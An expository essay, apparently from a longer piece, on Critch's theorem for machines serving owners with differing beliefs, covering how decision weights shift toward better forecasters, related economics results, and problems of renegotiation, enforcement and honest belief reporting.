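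When every move succeeded, the machine first headed for the second owner's goal. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned towards the first owner's goal. A successful move is 1.25 times as likely on firm ice as on slippery ice, so eight of them multiply the first owner's relative weight by about six. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. The first owner had given failure a probability of zero, so their weight immediately fell to zero and the machine went to the second owner's goal.

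Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing owner would expect at each position on the two routes. From each position, they simulated 100 continuations in the world that the losing owner believed in and averaged the rewards. On firm ice, the second owner would have stayed optimistic until the machine turned, and then expected much less. On slippery ice, the first owner would have known after one move that the machine would never reach their goal. The researchers note that losing owners may be tempted to end the cooperation.

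The experiment shows that a machine can follow the rule, which the theorem already implied. It has no human owners, so it can't show whether people would accept the result. One reviewer, in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2018), doubted that people would accept it, because they often prefer a fair policy to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else. The slippery ice case also shows how harshly the rule penalises overconfidence, since an owner who had given a failed move a probability of 1 percent instead of zero would have kept some influence.

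### Losing almost all influence

Ben's weight can't fall below 0.2 when the farmers disagree about one decade, but it can get arbitrarily close to 0 if they disagree again every year. Suppose Ana thinks each year has an independent 0.8 chance of being wet, and Ben thinks the chance is 0.2. Each wet year multiplies the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's by 4, and each dry year divides it by 4. After six wet years and four dry ones, Ana has 16 times Ben's weight, or 0.94 against 0.06. After 60 wet years and 40 dry ones, the ratio is more than a trillion to one.

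This happens even if Ana is wrong, as long as she is less wrong than the other farmer. A true chance of 0.6 would be one such case. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture, shows that the winner is the person whose model has the lower relative entropy from the truth. If two different models are equally far from the truth, as the farmers' would be with a true chance of 0.5, the weights never stop swinging between values near 0 and values near 1.

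The lecture simplifies a well-known result about markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in any Pareto optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and how much they discount the future determine who survives and who ends up with nothing, so a large initial weight can only delay the loss.

QuantEcon simulates 10,000 histories of 100 periods for two people who start with equal weights. When one person's model is correct, that person's average share of consumption ends at 1.000 to three decimal places. When a coin toss each period decides which of the two models generates the data, neither model is correct, but the person with the closer model still ends with 92 percent on average. Complete markets divide consumption the same way as a planner with suitable initial weights, so a planner who dislikes this result can't avoid it by leaving the division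 to such markets.

These examples assume that nobody learns, which greatly affects the results. Suppose instead that the farmers treat the yearly chance of rain as an unknown number *x*. Ana thinks high values more likely, with a density of 4x³, and Ben thinks low values more likely, with a density of 4(1 − x)³. Their first forecasts are still 0.8 and 0.2, but both now revise their forecasts every year. After six wet years and four dry ones, Ana has only 2.4 times Ben's weight. If the true chance is 0.6, the ratio approaches (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4, and Ben's weight settles at about 0.23. A farmer who starts with a poor guess but learns from the evidence therefore loses some influence, while one who refuses to learn loses nearly all of it.

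Differences in patience can also change people's weights. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, shows that a planner who adds up discounted utilities and sticks to her plans must multiply each person's weight by their discount factor every year. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, Ana has about eight times Ben's weight after 50 years, even if they agree about the weather.

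### Should a good forecaster decide whose fields to flood?

The machine's owners would want this rule at the start, but their agreement on it is spurious unanimity, since each expects to gain influence at the other's expense. The channel shows what can follow. Suppose the barrier is unaffordable and two forecasts of "wet" have arrived. Ana now gives a wet decade a probability of 0.985 and expects to gain 1.9 from the channel. Ben has also changed his mind. He gives it 0.8 and expects to lose 2.8. With the new weights the channel scores

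0.76 × 1.9 − 0.24 × 2.8 = 0.8,

so the machine digs it. Both farmers now expect rain, Ben no longer wants the channel, and the loss to him is larger than the gain to Ana. The machine digs only because Ben's earlier forecast has cut his weight to less than a third of Ana's.

Blume and colleagues prove a more general result for people who dislike risk. If two people disagree, a division of goods that gives both of them something and is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs can't be Pareto optimal under any true probabilities. Optimality under a single true model requires the exchange rate between one person's utility and another's to be the same in every history, whereas optimality under people's own beliefs requires it to change with each person's record as a forecaster. When everyone is equally patient, a division that is optimal under the truth also keeps everybody's consumption above some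 positive level forever, so poor forecasters are not slowly ruined.

Critch discusses one interpretation of the shifting weights, in which the machine behaves as if one owner were right about both the facts and the values, and evidence about the facts would show which one. Critch calls this a bit unnatural and notes that many people consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" in this way. It seems to be a mistake here, since Ana's crops would not matter more than Ben's just because she predicted the rain correctly.

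The better defence of the rule is that the owners agreed to it. Hayashi discusses the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, who each begin the summer with two units of food. The ant saves one, and the grasshopper eats both. If someone divides the ant's remaining unit equally in winter, the ant gets 1 unit in summer and 0.5 in winter, while the grasshopper gets 2 and 0.5. Equal shares seem fair for the winter alone but are unfair over the whole year. Hayashi concludes that a group should not treat the past merely as information about the future. There should also be an ethical reason for keeping an agreement, beyond the fact that nobody would make one if people could ignore it later. By the same reasoning, cancelling the deal after a forecast of "wet" would be unfair to Ana, because Ben has already enjoyed the chance of winning.

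That argument works for two well-advised companies that sign a contract. It works much less well for a public planner, because most of the people her decisions affect never signed anything, and some are not yet born. She would be inferring their consent from their preferences.

A planner who cares about equality can shift the weights in the opposite direction. In one of Hayashi's rules, where everyone is equally patient, the planner multiplies each person's initial weight by e^(−k × past utility), where *k* measures her dislike of inequality. If *k* is 0.5 and Ana has had 2 more units of utility than Ben, equal weights become 0.27 for Ana and 0.73 for Ben. This planner is also consistent over time, so a planner can be consistent without favouring the winners.

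### Keeping to the plan, joining and renegotiating

Instead of shifting the weights, the planner could keep them fixed and use each person's own updated belief. Or she could start with a single belief, update it, and keep the weights on people's utilities fixed.

Using people's own beliefs with fixed weights leads the planner to break her own plans. Suppose the barrier is the only project, and she can wait for one forecast. At the start, with equal weights, Ana's and Ben's expected gains sum to 2.2 if she builds only after a "wet" forecast and 2.0 if she builds whatever the forecast. She therefore plans not to build after "dry". But if the forecast is "dry", Ana gives a wet decade a probability of 0.5 and expects to gain 1 from the barrier, while Ben expects to lose 0.76. The total is positive, so the planner builds. If the weights shift to 0.32 for Ana and 0.68 for Ben, the weighted sum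 is −0.2 and the planner keeps to her plan.

A planner with a single belief has no such trouble. If she starts at 0.5, a forecast of "dry" lowers her probability to 0.2, and she doesn't build, as planned. She too gives more weight to the better forecaster. Her 0.2 averages the farmers' updated beliefs with weights of 0.32 and 0.68, the same weights the machine would use. But she applies those weights only to the farmers' beliefs and still counts their interests equally. When the farmers want the same things, as they do with the barrier, she and the machine make the same decisions. Their decisions differ on policies like the channel, which she never digs.

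Her difficulty is getting people to join. The table shows how the three rules deal with the cake, with equal initial weights.

| Rule | Does the planner keep to her plan? | What Alice and Bob each expect | Who wants to change the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's belief, shifting weights | Yes | 27 | The loser, once the colour is known |
| Each person's belief, fixed weights | No | 20 | Both, before the colour is known |
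| One updated belief, fixed weights | Yes | 20 | Both, before the colour is known |

If Alice and Bob could each get 24 on their own, they would accept a shared robot only under the first rule. Critch points out that the theorem does not account for such alternatives. A robot that serves Alice and never considers Bob is also Pareto optimal, but Bob would not pay for it. The owners still have to bargain over the initial weights, and the theorem only describes how those weights change afterwards.

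If the weights are fixed, both owners have a reason to renegotiate before the evidence arrives, and they may not need the planner's permission. Alice and Bob can let the robot cut the cake in half and privately agree that whoever is wrong about the colour will hand over their half. A planner who refuses to settle bets protects people only if she can also stop them from betting with each other, or at least doesn't enforce those bets.

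With shifting weights, the pressure to renegotiate comes later and from only one owner. Once the cake looks red, Bob expects to get nothing and would welcome any new deal, but Alice has no reason to offer one. As long as both owners have some weight, the rest of the policy is still Pareto optimal, so no other policy available to the machine would be better for both. If Bob can switch the robot off or take his half by force, the agreement is worth little to Alice, and she should foresee that before signing. The owners may also have options that the machine lacks. For example, after two forecasts of "wet", Ben would gladly give Ana 2 units of utility to stop the channel, and she would accept because she expects only 1.9 from it.

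A joint machine with shifting weights therefore needs strong enforcement, and needs it most when one owner has lost nearly all influence. Owners who doubt they could enforce the deal might agree on a minimum weight for everyone. Each would expect to gain a little less, but an owner who lost influence would have less reason to leave.

### Reporting beliefs to the machine

The robot also has to find out what its owners believe, and the rule doesn't always discourage them from lying. One NeurIPS reviewer thought it would, because owners gain influence by supplying a model that fits the observations. The cake example is an exception. Suppose Bob is honest, but Alice, who is 90 percent sure of red, tells the robot that she thinks red and green are equally likely.

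- If the cake looks red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 15 and a split scores 12, so she still gets it all.
- If it looks green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9. A split scores 28 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 27, so Alice gets half.

Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her real belief, more than the 27 she would get by being honest. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18. Alice gains because she keeps enough weight to win when the cake looks red and keeps more weight than she should when it looks green. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems a complete theory would have to solve.

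The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them. If Ben has rainfall records that Ana has never seen, she should not want to bet against him. Critch suggests that she might accept a lower weight in exchange for the records, but leaves open how the owners should decide how much weight she gives up.
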